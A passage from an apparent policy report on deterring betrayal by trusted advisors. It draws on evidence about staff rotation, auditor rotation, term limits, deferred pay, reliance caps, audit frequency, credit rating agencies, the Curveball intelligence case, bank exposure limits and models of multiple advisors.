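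All four experiments concern collusion between two parties. An advisor who steers a fund's money into a company it secretly owns needs no partner, so rotation reduces its V but has no collusion to disrupt. The results are more relevant to advisors who take payments from outsiders, such as the commissions in Gervais and Thanassoulis's model. But Abbink changed the pairs after every decision, while a five-year posting gives an official and a briber plenty of time to learn to trust each other.

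### Moving customs officers

Customs services have used rotation widely because their officers handle valuable goods in remote places and often know the local traders. Bergin (2023) found little field evidence on rotation in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review written for an anti-corruption research service. In a Kenyan survey of 107 people working in customs, 70% agreed that rotation had improved revenue collection and 11% disagreed. Moldova moved 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. At the office in Cahul, where 80% of the staff changed, the administration reported collecting more in one week than in the previous month.

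The Moldovan result is striking, but it comes from the agency that ran the policy and covers a single week. New officers who know their superiors are watching may be strict at first and relax later. The Kenyan figure measures the opinions of people who worked in the system they were judging.

Bergin also describes several failures. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks were strong enough to adapt quickly when officers moved to new border crossings. In Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation failed to stop bribery in one customs division, which had copied its methods from other divisions. In Benin, officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then stepped up their own corruption, partly to recover the money.

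Rotation also gives power to whoever controls the schedule. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to organized criminals, who could then work out which officers would be where. Rotation can also benefit people who stay in place. In an economic model that Bergin discusses, clients find it not worthwhile to build a relationship with each new officer, so a permanent middleman does it for them and charges each client a commission. Corruption can increase as a result, unless officers move too often for the middleman to keep up. The fund would face a similar risk if it changed its advisor every five years but left the same employee in charge of choosing the next one.

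### Rotating auditors

Auditing provides far more data. An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's financial statements for investors. A senior accountant at an accounting firm, called the audit partner, leads the audit, so a rule can require a new partner, a new firm or both.

The United States has required audit partner rotation since 1978, at first every seven years. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress cut the limit to five years in 2002. The US audit regulator raised the idea of requiring firm rotation in 2011, but most of the 684 letters it received opposed it, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid it. The European Union has limited partners to seven years and firms to ten since 2016. Member states can allow a firm to stay for up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if two firms share the audit.

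An auditor's incentives differ from those of the fund's advisor because the company pays the auditor and influences whether it is reappointed, while investors rely on its work. Future fees can therefore tempt an auditor to go easy on the company, and an auditor in its final year may have less reason to do so. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) summarizes research that fits this idea. Belgian auditors issued more critical opinions in the last year of their three-year terms, and Italian auditors became more conservative in the final years of an engagement. Auditing is therefore a useful test of whether a newcomer takes a fresh look, but a poor guide to how an advisor will behave in the final year when the client both pays for the advice and relies on it.

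*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) classified 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 favored rotation, 41 opposed it, 33 were neutral and 11 reached different conclusions about rotating partners and rotating firms. One reason for the disagreement is that 52 of the 80 studies devoted to firm rotation came from countries that had never required it. Many instead examined how long auditors had worked for the same company, and US studies of this kind found that longer relationships went with better audits.

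That finding is weak evidence about compulsory rotation. A company with sound accounts has little reason to change its auditor, while one whose auditor raises objections has a strong reason, so good accounts may be a cause of long relationships as well as a result. Studies of countries that had required firm rotation, such as Italy and Brazil, were more favorable to it. But in Indonesia and South Korea, audit quality fell under the rule and improved after its repeal.

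#### Do newcomers take a fresh look?

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined 6,103 annual audit reports on companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022. European auditors must list the "key audit matters" they considered most significant, such as the valuation of an acquired business. When the firm and partner stayed the same, the average report contained 0.53 matters that had not appeared the year before. A new partner from the same firm raised this only to 0.62, while a new firm raised it to 1.03.

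New firms also dropped more of the previous year's matters, an average of 1.12 compared with 0.61 when nothing had changed. The average total was nearly the same, at 2.59 compared with 2.47. The new firms were checking different things, which makes it harder for a company to predict what its auditor will examine, but the figures do not establish that they found more wrongdoing.

*Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) covers 25,756 annual observations of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023, when audit partners could serve a company for at most five years. It measures accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs before or after the cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to inflate profits, so unusually large ones suggest weak auditing. Accruals quality did not change in the year after a new partner took over within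 the same audit firm, whether or not the rule had forced the change. After a company switched audit firms, quality was better only from the second year on. Australia does not require companies to switch firms, so these companies had chosen to, and some may have been trying to improve their accounts.

Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, found the opposite in Italy: changing the audit partner improved audit quality, and changing the firm as well added nothing.

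A new partner often makes little difference, perhaps because of how accounting firms manage the handover. US research summarized by Biswas and colleagues found that incoming partners at large firms often shadow their predecessors before taking over. This preserves knowledge of the client, but the new partner also learns the predecessor's view of it. A new partner may also hesitate to expose a colleague's mistakes, since the firm would share the blame. Replacing an AI model with a newer one from the same company raises a similar concern.

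#### What the outgoing auditor does

A study of auditors in China by Lennox, Wu and Zhang is the best evidence that an expected successor can improve conduct. Using confidential government data, it found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. The departing partners seem to have fixed problems before their successors could find them. They were leaving the client but not their firm or profession, so they still had a reputation to protect.

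A short term can also weaken an auditor's effort. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven. If the first partner serves all seven, the next has only two before the whole firm must leave. *Short Horizon for audit partner and audit quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2024) found that audit quality was lower under partners with the shorter term. The researchers argue that these partners have less reason to learn about the client because they have less time to benefit from the knowledge. A firm could reduce the problem by dividing its nine years more evenly between partners.

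#### Choosing a lenient auditor behind a rule

Companies sometimes look for an auditor who will give them a favorable opinion, a practice known as opinion shopping. Compulsory rotation could hide this, because a company that is required to change auditors does not have to explain why it did. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* tested this with South Korean data from 2000 to 2009. Korea required companies to keep an auditor for three years at a time, and in 2006 also began requiring them to change auditors after six years.

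The study used data from companies with a free choice to predict whether keeping or switching auditors would give each company a better chance of a clean opinion. It then identified cases in which the law imposed the choice the company would have preferred. Companies required to keep an auditor they would have wanted to keep received fewer critical opinions, showed more signs of manipulated accounts, and tended to stay with that auditor once they were free to leave. The study found no such effects when the law forced a company to switch.

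This suggests that continuity protects a cozy relationship better than rotation creates one. But the study covered 6,962 cases of compulsory retention and only 494 of compulsory rotation, so it was more likely to miss an effect of rotation. The preferences are also estimates from a model. The study cites another Korean study that concluded the opposite, that rotation increased opinion shopping and compulsory retention reduced it.

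#### What the measures miss

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. More restatements after a change of partner could mean that newcomers catch old errors, miss new ones, or both. One US study summarized by Biswas and colleagues found that companies discovered and announced more restatements after a new partner arrived. Another found limited evidence that the accounts from a new partner's first years were more likely to need correcting later.

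None of these measures identifies an auditor who knowingly approved false accounts. Accruals can be large because a business is growing or its future is hard to estimate, and key audit matters record only what the auditor chose to report. An average over thousands of ordinary audits is also weak evidence about a rare betrayal that may happen once in an auditor's career.

Studies done after a rule takes effect may also fail to detect its benefit. If partners work carefully for all five years because they know a successor is coming, audit quality will look the same before and after each handover. The Australian result is therefore consistent with either a useless rule or a very effective one. Some earlier Australian research suggests the rule is effective, because it found that audit quality declined when partners stayed for more than seven years, which the present rule no longer allows.

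### Mayors who cannot run again

Term limits on elected officials show more clearly what happens when a job has a known end. Brazilian mayors can serve at most two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors can seek re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits of municipal spending to compare the two groups. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than those who could not.

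The effect was larger where people had less access to information and where the courts were less likely to punish corruption. This fits the honesty condition, in which the threat of losing a bond or going to prison can make up for a small V. It suggests that a decision-maker should strengthen other penalties before introducing a term limit.

Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways. They have had four more years to learn how to steal without getting caught, which would exaggerate the last-period effect. But voters have had a chance to remove the worst first-term mayors, which would hide part of the effect. Ferraz and Finan controlled for many such differences, though no study of this kind can control for all of them.

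Mayors also differ from advisors in that they control money directly and voters judge them on much besides honesty. Some hope for another office after their second term, so their V does not fall to zero. The fund should therefore rely more on the direction of the Brazilian result than on its size. Mayors who could run again still stole, so the prospect of keeping the job reduced corruption but did not end it.

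### Softening the end date

The fund could keep the advisor from knowing which year will be its last. Suppose the fund draws lots at the end of each year instead of fixing a five-year term, with a one-in-five chance that the advisor must leave. The average stay is still five years, but the advisor always has an 80% chance of earning next year's fee, a 64% chance of earning the one after that, and so on. Its future fees are therefore worth about $2.6 million in every year. Under the fixed term, they are worth an average of $1.6 million and fall to zero at the end.

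A random end date also avoids the problem in Schottmüller's model, where a known final period destroys trust in all the earlier ones. But it does little against a $20 million temptation, and it works only if nobody can learn or influence the result of the draw. Some advisors would also stay much longer than intended, with about one in nine still there after ten years. A maximum term would prevent this but bring back a known last year.

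Institutions can also hold back some of an advisor's pay until well after the advisor has left, as banks do with bonuses. If the fund kept $200,000 from each of the five annual fees and paid it out two years after the term, the advisor would have $1 million at stake on its last day, worth $810,000 at the example's discount factor. This would deter betrayal somewhat, but it is much less than the $6.25 million the advisor could take in the fifth year.

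The fund therefore also needs a bond, which can be smaller if the successor audits the previous advisor's work. If the fund has a 50% chance of detecting a betrayal, it needs a $12.5 million bond to deter a $6.25 million theft in the advisor's final year. If the handover audit raises that chance to 90%, a $6.9 million bond is enough. Without rotation, the fund needed a $31 million bond to deter a $20 million betrayal with a 50% chance of detection. Rotation can therefore make bonds much more affordable, provided that the fund limits what newcomers can do and the successor checks carefully.

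Successors do not always have a reason to check carefully. If two advisors expect to take turns, each may overlook problems in the other's work. The EU makes this harder by requiring an audit firm that has reached its time limit to stay away from that client for four years. But in Federsel's sample, 72% of the companies that changed firms moved from one of the four largest accounting firms to another. With so few candidates, a firm may later be replaced by the one whose work it is checking. The fund could pay the successor a reward for each problem it finds, though it would have to guard against invented ones.

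Banks can get some of the benefits of a successor without ending anyone's job. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised them to keep employees in sensitive positions away from work for at least two consecutive weeks each year. A colleague takes over the accounts and answers customers' calls during the absence, and may notice something wrong. This raises p, while V stays high because the employee expects to return.

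The practice works best against frauds that need constant attention. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader whose unauthorized bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, had taken only four days off in the previous year. He later told investigators that a trader who never takes a vacation does not want to leave his book to someone else. But a single piece of bad advice may need no upkeep. If the fund's advisor recommends a worthless investment and then goes on vacation, a stand-in who handles only the current work will have no reason to look at it. To catch it, the fund would have to ask the stand-in to re-examine the advisor's largest past recommendations from the original evidence.

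## How much should any one source be allowed to decide?

A reliance cap limits how much of a decision may rest on one source, whatever its record, and so removes some of the advisor's power to do harm. Bonds and rotation leave the advisor able to do great harm but try to make doing it unattractive. Unlike them, a cap takes no money from the advisor and sets no end date.

### The cap implied by the honesty condition

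Without a bond, the cap is $9 million, the largest gain that the advisor's future fees can outweigh, or $4.5 million if half of all betrayals go undetected. An $11 million bond would raise those limits to $20 million and $10 million. For an advisor on a five-year term with no bond, the cap would start at about $3.1 million and fall to zero in the final year. The advisor can still advise on larger decisions, but the fund needs another basis for acting, such as its own analysis of the original evidence.

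The limit applies to the advisor's gain, which may be much smaller than the investment. If the advisor could divert 5% of the money through a hidden commission, a $9 million cap would allow an investment of $180 million. If the advisor secretly owned the company receiving the money and could take all of it, the same cap would allow only $9 million, and the fund rarely knows which case applies.

The cap also has to apply to the total across all advice whose results are still unknown. An advisor limited to $4 million per decision could corrupt three decisions in the same year and collect $12 million before the fund discovered the first.

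In the rotation example, the amount the advisor could take grew by $1.25 million with each year of service, so a $9 million cap would change nothing for the first seven years. In the eighth year, the fund would be ready to trust the advisor with $10 million, and the cap would block $1 million of it. By the sixteenth year, the cap would block $11 million of $20 million.

Fifteen good years do not raise the cap, because the advisor still earns the same fee and has the same amount to lose. They may lower it if the fund comes to trust the advisor and stops checking its work. If the fund then misses half of all betrayals, the cap falls to $4.5 million, which the advisor passed in its fourth year. The fund's staff therefore have to restrict the advisor most when they have the most evidence in its favor. If the advisor is honest, they will also be turning down good advice or paying to check it,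 and they will see that cost every year but may never see the benefit.

### Starting small

Caps can also rise on a schedule. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson analyzed how two partners decide to change the stakes of their relationship over time when neither knows whether the other wants lasting cooperation or is waiting to betray. Low initial stakes limit the damage from an early betrayal. Watson showed that two well-intentioned partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, as long as they start small enough.

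How fast the stakes grow affects when an opportunist betrays. Suppose an opportunist with a discount factor of 0.9 can take $100,000 today. If the stakes grow by 5% a year, next year's $105,000 is worth only $94,500 now, so it betrays at once and exposes itself while the loss is still $100,000. If they grow by 20%, next year's $120,000 is worth $108,000 now, so it waits. The dividing line is growth of about 11% a year. A decision-maker who raises the stakes quickly after a few good results therefore gives opportunists a reason to behave well until there is more to take.

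A generous fee has the same effect. The fund's advisor earns $1 million a year and would not betray anyone for $100,000, even if the stakes never grew. Starting small limits how much the fund can lose to impatient opportunists, but it still needs the $9 million cap to guard against patient ones.

### Checking a trusted advisor less often

Most institutions check an advisor less as their trust grows. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov 2025, Toulouse School of Economics) models when this is rational. In each period, the advisor tells the truth or deceives, and the decision-maker either trusts the advisor or pays for a check that always reveals the truth. The advisor can see whether a check took place, and a detected deception ends the relationship. The decision-maker checks while its confidence in the advisor is below a cutoff, so checks become rarer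 as they keep finding the advisor honest.

In this model, the advisor can build a reputation only through checks. When the decision-maker trusts the advisor without checking, it learns nothing, so its confidence doesn't change. An institution that counts every year without a scandal as a good year is giving its advisor credit that nobody has verified.

In a simplified version, the chance of a check needed to deter deception depends only on the discount factor, δ, and equals (1 − δ) ÷ δ, which is about 11% when δ is 0.9 and 5% when δ is 0.95. The honesty condition gives the same answer. Because the advisor can gain the same amount in every period, the future gains it would lose when δ is 0.9 are worth nine times what it can take today, so a one-in-nine chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

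The calculation assumes that the stakes never change. If the next decision were worth ten times the usual amount, the advisor would gain more from deceiving the fund than it could lose, and even the certainty of being checked afterward would not deter it. The fund would have to check the advice before acting on it, as a cap requires for any decision above the limit.

Lukyanov's formula for the cutoff also shows how much more cautious to be when the stakes are larger. Suppose a check costs 1% of what the advisor would gain by deceiving, and each visible check lowers the chance of deception in the next period by 50 percentage points. At a discount factor of 0.9, the decision-maker stops checking once it is 80% confident that the advisor is honest. If the stakes are ten times larger and a check costs the same amount, it keeps checking until it is 98% confident.

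Strategies that check only occasionally can also survive competition with strategies designed to exploit them. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, simulated populations of 100 agents that play repeated games in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. One strategy checks its partner in every round until it has seen three cooperative moves, then in only a quarter of rounds. If it catches the partner cheating, it goes back to checking every round and responds to each betrayal in kind. A rival strategy cooperates until it has earned this trust, then cheats in every remaining round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheating always earns more in a single round, the occasional checkers were the most successful group when checks had a moderate cost. When the cost was high, agents that always cheated became the most common.

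The payoffs explain why the exploiters did not take over. In a game of about 50 rounds, an exploiter whose partner checks a quarter of the rounds cheats for an average of four rounds before the partner catches it. At the strongest temptation in the study, those rounds earn it 8 points, while 47 more rounds of cooperation would have earned 47. If the partner checks only 4% of rounds, the exploiter cheats for about 21 rounds and earns nearly 43 points. Perret and colleagues found that lowering the rate of checking from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increased it in two milder games.

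Every round in this study also has the same stakes, so an exploiter has to cheat many times to profit. But an advisor waiting for one $20 million decision needs to escape only one check. The fund can reasonably check a trusted advisor's routine work less often, but it should choose whether to check a large decision based on the decision's size, not the advisor's record.

### When reputation disciplines a credit rating agency

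Few private advisors have decided as much for as many people as credit rating agencies. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, from AAA downward. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, trace how US regulators built those grades into law. In 1936 national banks could buy only bonds that at least two rating manuals classed as investment grade. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used ratings from approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed, and other regulators copied the idea. In the early 1970s the agencies also began charging bond issuers instead of the investors who use the ratings.

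The agencies have long argued that they would not risk their reputation to please a client. This is convincing for a single bond. According to Jeon and Lovo, an agency would typically charge $80,000 to $100,000 to rate a $200 million corporate bond, while Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, earned a net income of $701 million in 2007. At a discount factor of 0.9, future profits at that level would be worth $6.3 billion. If one false rating could destroy all those profits, a 1-in-60,000 chance of discovery would be enough to deter the agency. But an agency that relaxes its standards does so for thousands of securities at once and collects all the fees before the first default.

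Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested the agencies' argument with a model similar to Benabou and Laroque's. In the model, investors do not know whether an agency is committed to the truth or opportunistic. The agency is paid only when it gives a high rating, because projects with low ratings do not go ahead, and its fee rises with its reputation. Reputation keeps an opportunistic agency honest only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency inflates at least some ratings whatever its reputation, and it inflates every rating it can once its reputation is good enough.

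A rating agency's honesty can depend on how much of its income comes from complex products. Suppose an agency could double its income from these products for a year by inflating their ratings, with a 5% chance that investors would notice and stop using any of its ratings. At a discount factor of 0.9, its future income is worth nine times this year's, so the expected loss is 45% of a year's income. The agency stays honest if complex products supply no more than 45% of its income. If the chance of discovery falls to 2%, the limit drops to 18%.

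The model can also produce cycles in which an agency with a high reputation inflates its ratings, loses some of that reputation when highly rated securities default, and grades honestly until it has rebuilt it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that these cycles depend on the agency's current reputation and not on the state of the economy. Their own model links ratings quality to the economy. In a boom, fees are high, few bad securities default and banks hire away the agency's best analysts, so accuracy becomes less rewarding and more expensive. The agency may use up its reputation by inflating ratings in the boom and rebuild it in the recession. The effect is weaker when booms and recessions tend to last.

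#### What happened before 2008

Much of the evidence from the financial crisis fits these models. Most of the complex products were structured securities, which banks made by pooling loans and selling claims on the pool. Some investors took the first losses so that others could be safer. Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime mortgage-backed securities rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years, other things being equal. Jeon and Lovo report that about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds, and that Moody's later downgraded 36,346 pieces of such securities. Moody's profits had tripled between 2002 and 2006.

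deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found no decline in the performance of corporate ratings during or after the crisis. The same companies, with the same names to protect, failed in one line of business and not in the other. A general loss of competence would not explain that, but a difference in what the agencies could gain would.

Honest error might also explain it, since structured securities were new and hard to assess. Jeon and Lovo note that in 2007 Fitch, the third-largest agency, was using a model that assumed house prices would keep rising and would have broken down if they had fallen by 2%. But research cited by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro found that agencies had adjusted their models' results, mostly upward. The adjustments grew from 2003 to 2007, and securities with larger adjustments were more likely to be downgraded later. This makes honest error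 a less convincing explanation, though analysts can talk themselves into optimism without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

A regulator that requires investors to use ratings does the opposite of capping an agency's influence. The requirement raises the agency's gain from a false rating, because more money moves on each one, and protects its future income, because clients still need ratings after investors have stopped believing them. Jeon and Lovo describe the view that agencies were in effect selling "regulatory licenses", and note that the largest ones remained very powerful after the crisis had ruined their reputations. They also cite a study of a smaller agency that the SEC approved in 2003. Approval affected the interest rates on bonds the agency had rated, most strongly near the line between investment grade and lower grades, where ratings had the most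 legal consequences.

In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published principles for reducing reliance on credit ratings. It asked governments to remove ratings from laws and regulations where they could, and asked banks and large investors to make their own credit assessments instead of following ratings mechanically. It was particularly concerned about downgrades that force many investors to sell at once.

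The United States had gone further that July, when Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required each federal agency "to remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" from its regulations and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced ratings of structured securities with a formula based on the underlying loans and on how much loss other investors would absorb first. The SEC took ratings out of its rules for money market funds in 2015.

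Many investors still depend on ratings. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) points out that the US change does not apply to state and local governments or directly to international regulators. Private contracts also refer to ratings, and many pension funds' own guidelines forbid buying bonds below a certain grade. Even investors who are free to ignore ratings may find it cheaper to read one than to analyze a bond themselves.

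Studies disagree about whether ratings improved. deHaan found that most measures of corporate rating performance rose after the crisis, possibly in response to public criticism and regulatory pressure. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after Dodd-Frank the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies may have been pessimistic to protect themselves, since other parts of the law had increased their legal risks. Neither study isolates the effect of section 939A. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that many observers still doubt that the threat of regulatory penalties or a damaged reputation is enough to deter agencies paid by issuers.

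State insurance regulators provide a clearer example of replacing one source with another. From 2009 they stopped using credit ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities, and instead paid the investment firms Pimco and BlackRock to estimate losses. Becker and Opp found that by 2012 insurers needed only about a fifth of the capital that the old system would have required. Because the regulators chose and paid the firms, issuers no longer had influence over the result. But each firm covered a different class of securities, so insurers' safety still depended on one firm's estimates for each class.

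### One source on Iraq's weapons

Governments have also had to learn to limit how much they rely on any one intelligence source. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans code-named him Curveball and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but did not let American intelligence officers question him. The agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his account.

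In October 2002 US intelligence agencies told Congress they had high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making them. Inspectors found none of these laboratories after the invasion, and the CIA withdrew the reports about them in 2004. Al-Janabi, the source of those reports, told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

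A presidential commission reported in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on mobile laboratories had come from Curveball. Powell had cited four sources, which sounded like corroboration. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of the other three was a fabricator, and analysts kept using his report because nobody had attached the warning to it. Lord Butler's British inquiry concluded in 2004 that the reports Britain had received on the laboratories were seriously flawed, and that several of the Secret Intelligence Service's own main sources on Iraq were unreliable or open to doubt.

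Curveball became credible through the volume and technical detail of his reports. He had never built a reputation by giving advice that anyone had checked, so he did not exploit one in the usual sense. In Lukyanov's model, 100 unchecked reports would have added nothing to his reputation. A cap on any one source's influence would still have helped. If analysts had set aside his reports and asked what they could still conclude, very little of the case for mobile laboratories would have remained.

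The rules that followed make this exercise easier. Since 2007, US intelligence analysts have had to identify their sources and describe anything that affects their credibility. In major assessments, they should also explain which sources matter most to the conclusions. For national estimates, the agencies that collected the information must formally assess the sources behind the main judgments. In Britain, the Butler inquiry pressed the Secret Intelligence Service to strengthen the staff who check agents' reliability independently of the officers who run them.

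All of these rules let an analyst rely on one source, but they help officials see how much a judgment depends on that source before they act. A ban would be hard to defend, because a single well-placed agent may be the only person outside a foreign government who knows its plans. The rules are weaker than a limit on how much one source can decide, since officials can read the warning and act anyway.

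### A limit written as a number

Bank regulators have set a much firmer limit. Under an international standard in force since 2019, a bank's exposure to one borrower, or one group of connected borrowers, may not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. The limit is 15% when one of the world's most important banks lends to another. A bank with $10 billion of this capital can therefore have at most $2.5 billion at risk with an ordinary borrower, and would survive with $7.5 billion if that borrower repaid nothing.

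The percentage does not rise with the borrower's reputation. A company with an AAA rating and fifty years of punctual payments faces the same limit as one that opened last year. Loan officers cannot argue for an exception based on a good record, which is the kind of evidence that would persuade the fund to loosen its own cap.

Regulators also require a bank to add together its exposures to companies when one controls another, or when the failure of one would probably bring down the other, so that borrowers who only appear to be separate count as one. Governments are the main exception to the limit of 25% of capital. A bank can lend far more than that to its own government, partly because governments want banks to buy their debt.

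### Why influence is harder to cap than money

Nobody can measure one advisor's influence on a decision as exactly as a bank can add up its loans. An investment committee may give the advisor one vote in five and still follow its advice every time, because the other four members read its report before forming a view. Sangiorgi and Spatt describe a similar effect among investors, who do less research of their own when ratings are available. The fund could ask its staff to write down their conclusions before they see the advisor's, then count how often they change them afterward. It could also repeat the decision without the advisor's evidence, as analysts could have done with Curveball. Both methods take time, and neither gives a number as clear as 25%.

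A requirement for two sources can fail if both rely on the same original source. Claims about Iraq's laboratories cited four sources but relied almost entirely on one man. Similarly, two credit ratings offer limited protection if both agencies assume that house prices will rise. Sangiorgi and Spatt warn that shared methods can put the whole financial system at risk even when many firms produce the information. Two ratings can still be better than one. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that pieces of structured securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers had shopped around and published only the most favorable rating.

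Institutions are most likely to abandon caps in an emergency, when a decision is large and there is no time to check the advice. US intelligence agencies wrote their October 2002 estimate on Iraq in less than three weeks. In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down the economy, the Federal Reserve announced it would buy corporate bonds, and used ratings from the major agencies to decide which companies qualified. Ten years earlier, Congress had told the Fed to remove ratings from its regulations. The program was not a regulation, and the Fed had no other measure it could apply to hundreds of companies within days.

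An advisor planning a betrayal would welcome an urgent decision, and may be able to create one by telling the fund that an opportunity will close on Friday. The fund should therefore decide in advance what replaces the cap when there is no time to wait. It could allow only investments that it can reverse within a few weeks, or pay a second analyst to know its accounts well enough to review a large recommendation overnight.

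## When do several advisors protect better than one?

A second advisor can raise the chance of detection, p, by letting the fund compare the two advisors' advice. If the fund alone would catch half of all betrayals and a second advisor would catch half of the rest, p rises to 75%. The risk of losing $9 million in future fees then outweighs a gain of up to $6.75 million for the first advisor, compared with $4.5 million before. If the second opinion arrives before the fund acts, it may prevent the loss altogether. But two advisors who take commissions from the same company may both recommend it, and their agreement will make the fund more confident in bad advice.

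### Experts who pull in different directions

Suppose the fund is deciding how much to invest in property. The right amount could be anything from zero to $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and the advisor knows what it is. The advisor earns a commission, so it wants the fund to invest $10 million more than the right amount. The fund knows about this bias but cannot correct for it by subtracting $10 million, because the advisor would expect that and add more.

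In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 paper, the standard model of such advice, the advisor can credibly convey at most whether the right amount is above or below $30 million. The fund then invests the midpoint of the reported range, which is $65 million for the upper range and $15 million for the lower. If the right amount is exactly $30 million, the advisor wants $40 million, which is equally far from both investments. If the right amount is lower, the advisor prefers the smaller investment, and if it is higher, the larger one, so the advisor has no reason to lie about the range.

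*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) presents a model in which adding a second expert with a similar bias does not help. Both experts know the right answer, and the second hears the first one's advice before speaking. If both want the fund to invest too much, the second has no reason to correct a small exaggeration by the first, because it suits them both. The fund does at least as well by consulting only the less biased expert.

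If one expert wants the fund to invest more and the other wants it to invest less, consulting both is always better than consulting one. An exaggeration that benefits the first expert hurts the second, who will object. The fund still cannot learn everything from a single exchange, because an objection does not reveal which expert is lying. Krishna and Morgan showed that a longer debate, in which the first expert can answer the second, can reveal the whole truth.

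The fund can also question two experts separately and invest the lower of the two figures they give. Suppose both experts want it to invest an extra $10 million. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating. But if each expects the other to add $10 million, neither has a reason to give a lower figure, and both can get what they want without ever speaking to each other.

These models assume that the fund knows each expert's bias, but an advisor planning a betrayal hides its interests. The fund can create an opposing interest by paying a second advisor for each serious flaw that advisor finds in a large recommendation. The second advisor will be inclined to exaggerate the flaws, so the fund should let the first advisor respond.

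### Asking each expert a different question

Many decisions have several parts, and an advisor with a strong interest in one part may have no reason to lie about another. Battaglini (2002) showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that a decision-maker can use this to learn the whole truth from two experts, even if their interests are very different from its own.

Suppose the fund is dividing its money between roads and property. The first advisor earns the same commission on both, so it wants the total to be too large but has no reason to distort the split. The second earns a commission only on property. Apart from their commissions, both want the fund to invest well. The fund asks the second advisor how much to invest in total and the first how many dollars of that should go into property.

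If the right amounts are $40 million for roads and $25 million for property, the first advisor answers $25 million for property and the second answers $65 million for the total. The second advisor cannot increase the investment in property by exaggerating the total, because the first advisor's answer sets that investment, and the first advisor cannot increase the total. Each does best by telling the truth, however large its commission. Similarly, a homeowner can ask a roofer which material lasts longest and an independent surveyor whether the roof needs replacing.

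The method fails if both advisors earn commissions only on property, because the fund then has no honest source on how much property to buy. It also fails if the advisors conspire, since they could answer $75 million and $35 million, which would move an extra $10 million into property and leave both better off. Some pairs of answers are impossible, such as $50 million of property in a total of $40 million. The fund would then know that someone had lied or made a mistake, but not who.

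### How likely is a corrupt majority?

A fund that knows nothing about its advisors' interests can still estimate how often advisors are corrupt. Suppose the fund follows the majority of three advisors, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt. If whether one is corrupt is independent of whether the others are, the chance that exactly two are corrupt is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%. The chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1%, so the chance of a corrupt majority is 2.8%.

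Now suppose that half the time the three advisors are either all corrupt or all honest, perhaps because the same company has paid them all. In those cases, the chance that they are all corrupt is still 10%. The overall chance of a corrupt majority is the average of 10% and 2.8%, or 6.4%. Three advisors are still safer than one, but the fund gets only half the protection that fully independent advisors would give it.

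The fund could instead give each advisor a veto. The following table assumes that corrupt advisors support bad proposals and oppose good ones, while honest advisors do the reverse.

| Rule | Bad proposal passes, independent advisors | Bad proposal passes, shared fate half the time | Good proposal fails, independent advisors | Good proposal fails, shared fate half the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
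| One advisor decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Each of three has a veto | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27.1% | 18.6% |

With independent advisors, vetoes almost eliminate bad investments, but the fund loses more than a quarter of its good ones. A corrupt advisor could also demand payment for withholding its veto. Vetoes therefore suit decisions where a mistake would be disastrous and a missed opportunity would do little harm. When advisors share a fate, vetoes are much less effective at stopping bad investments, because requiring more signatures doesn't help if all the advisors are corrupt.

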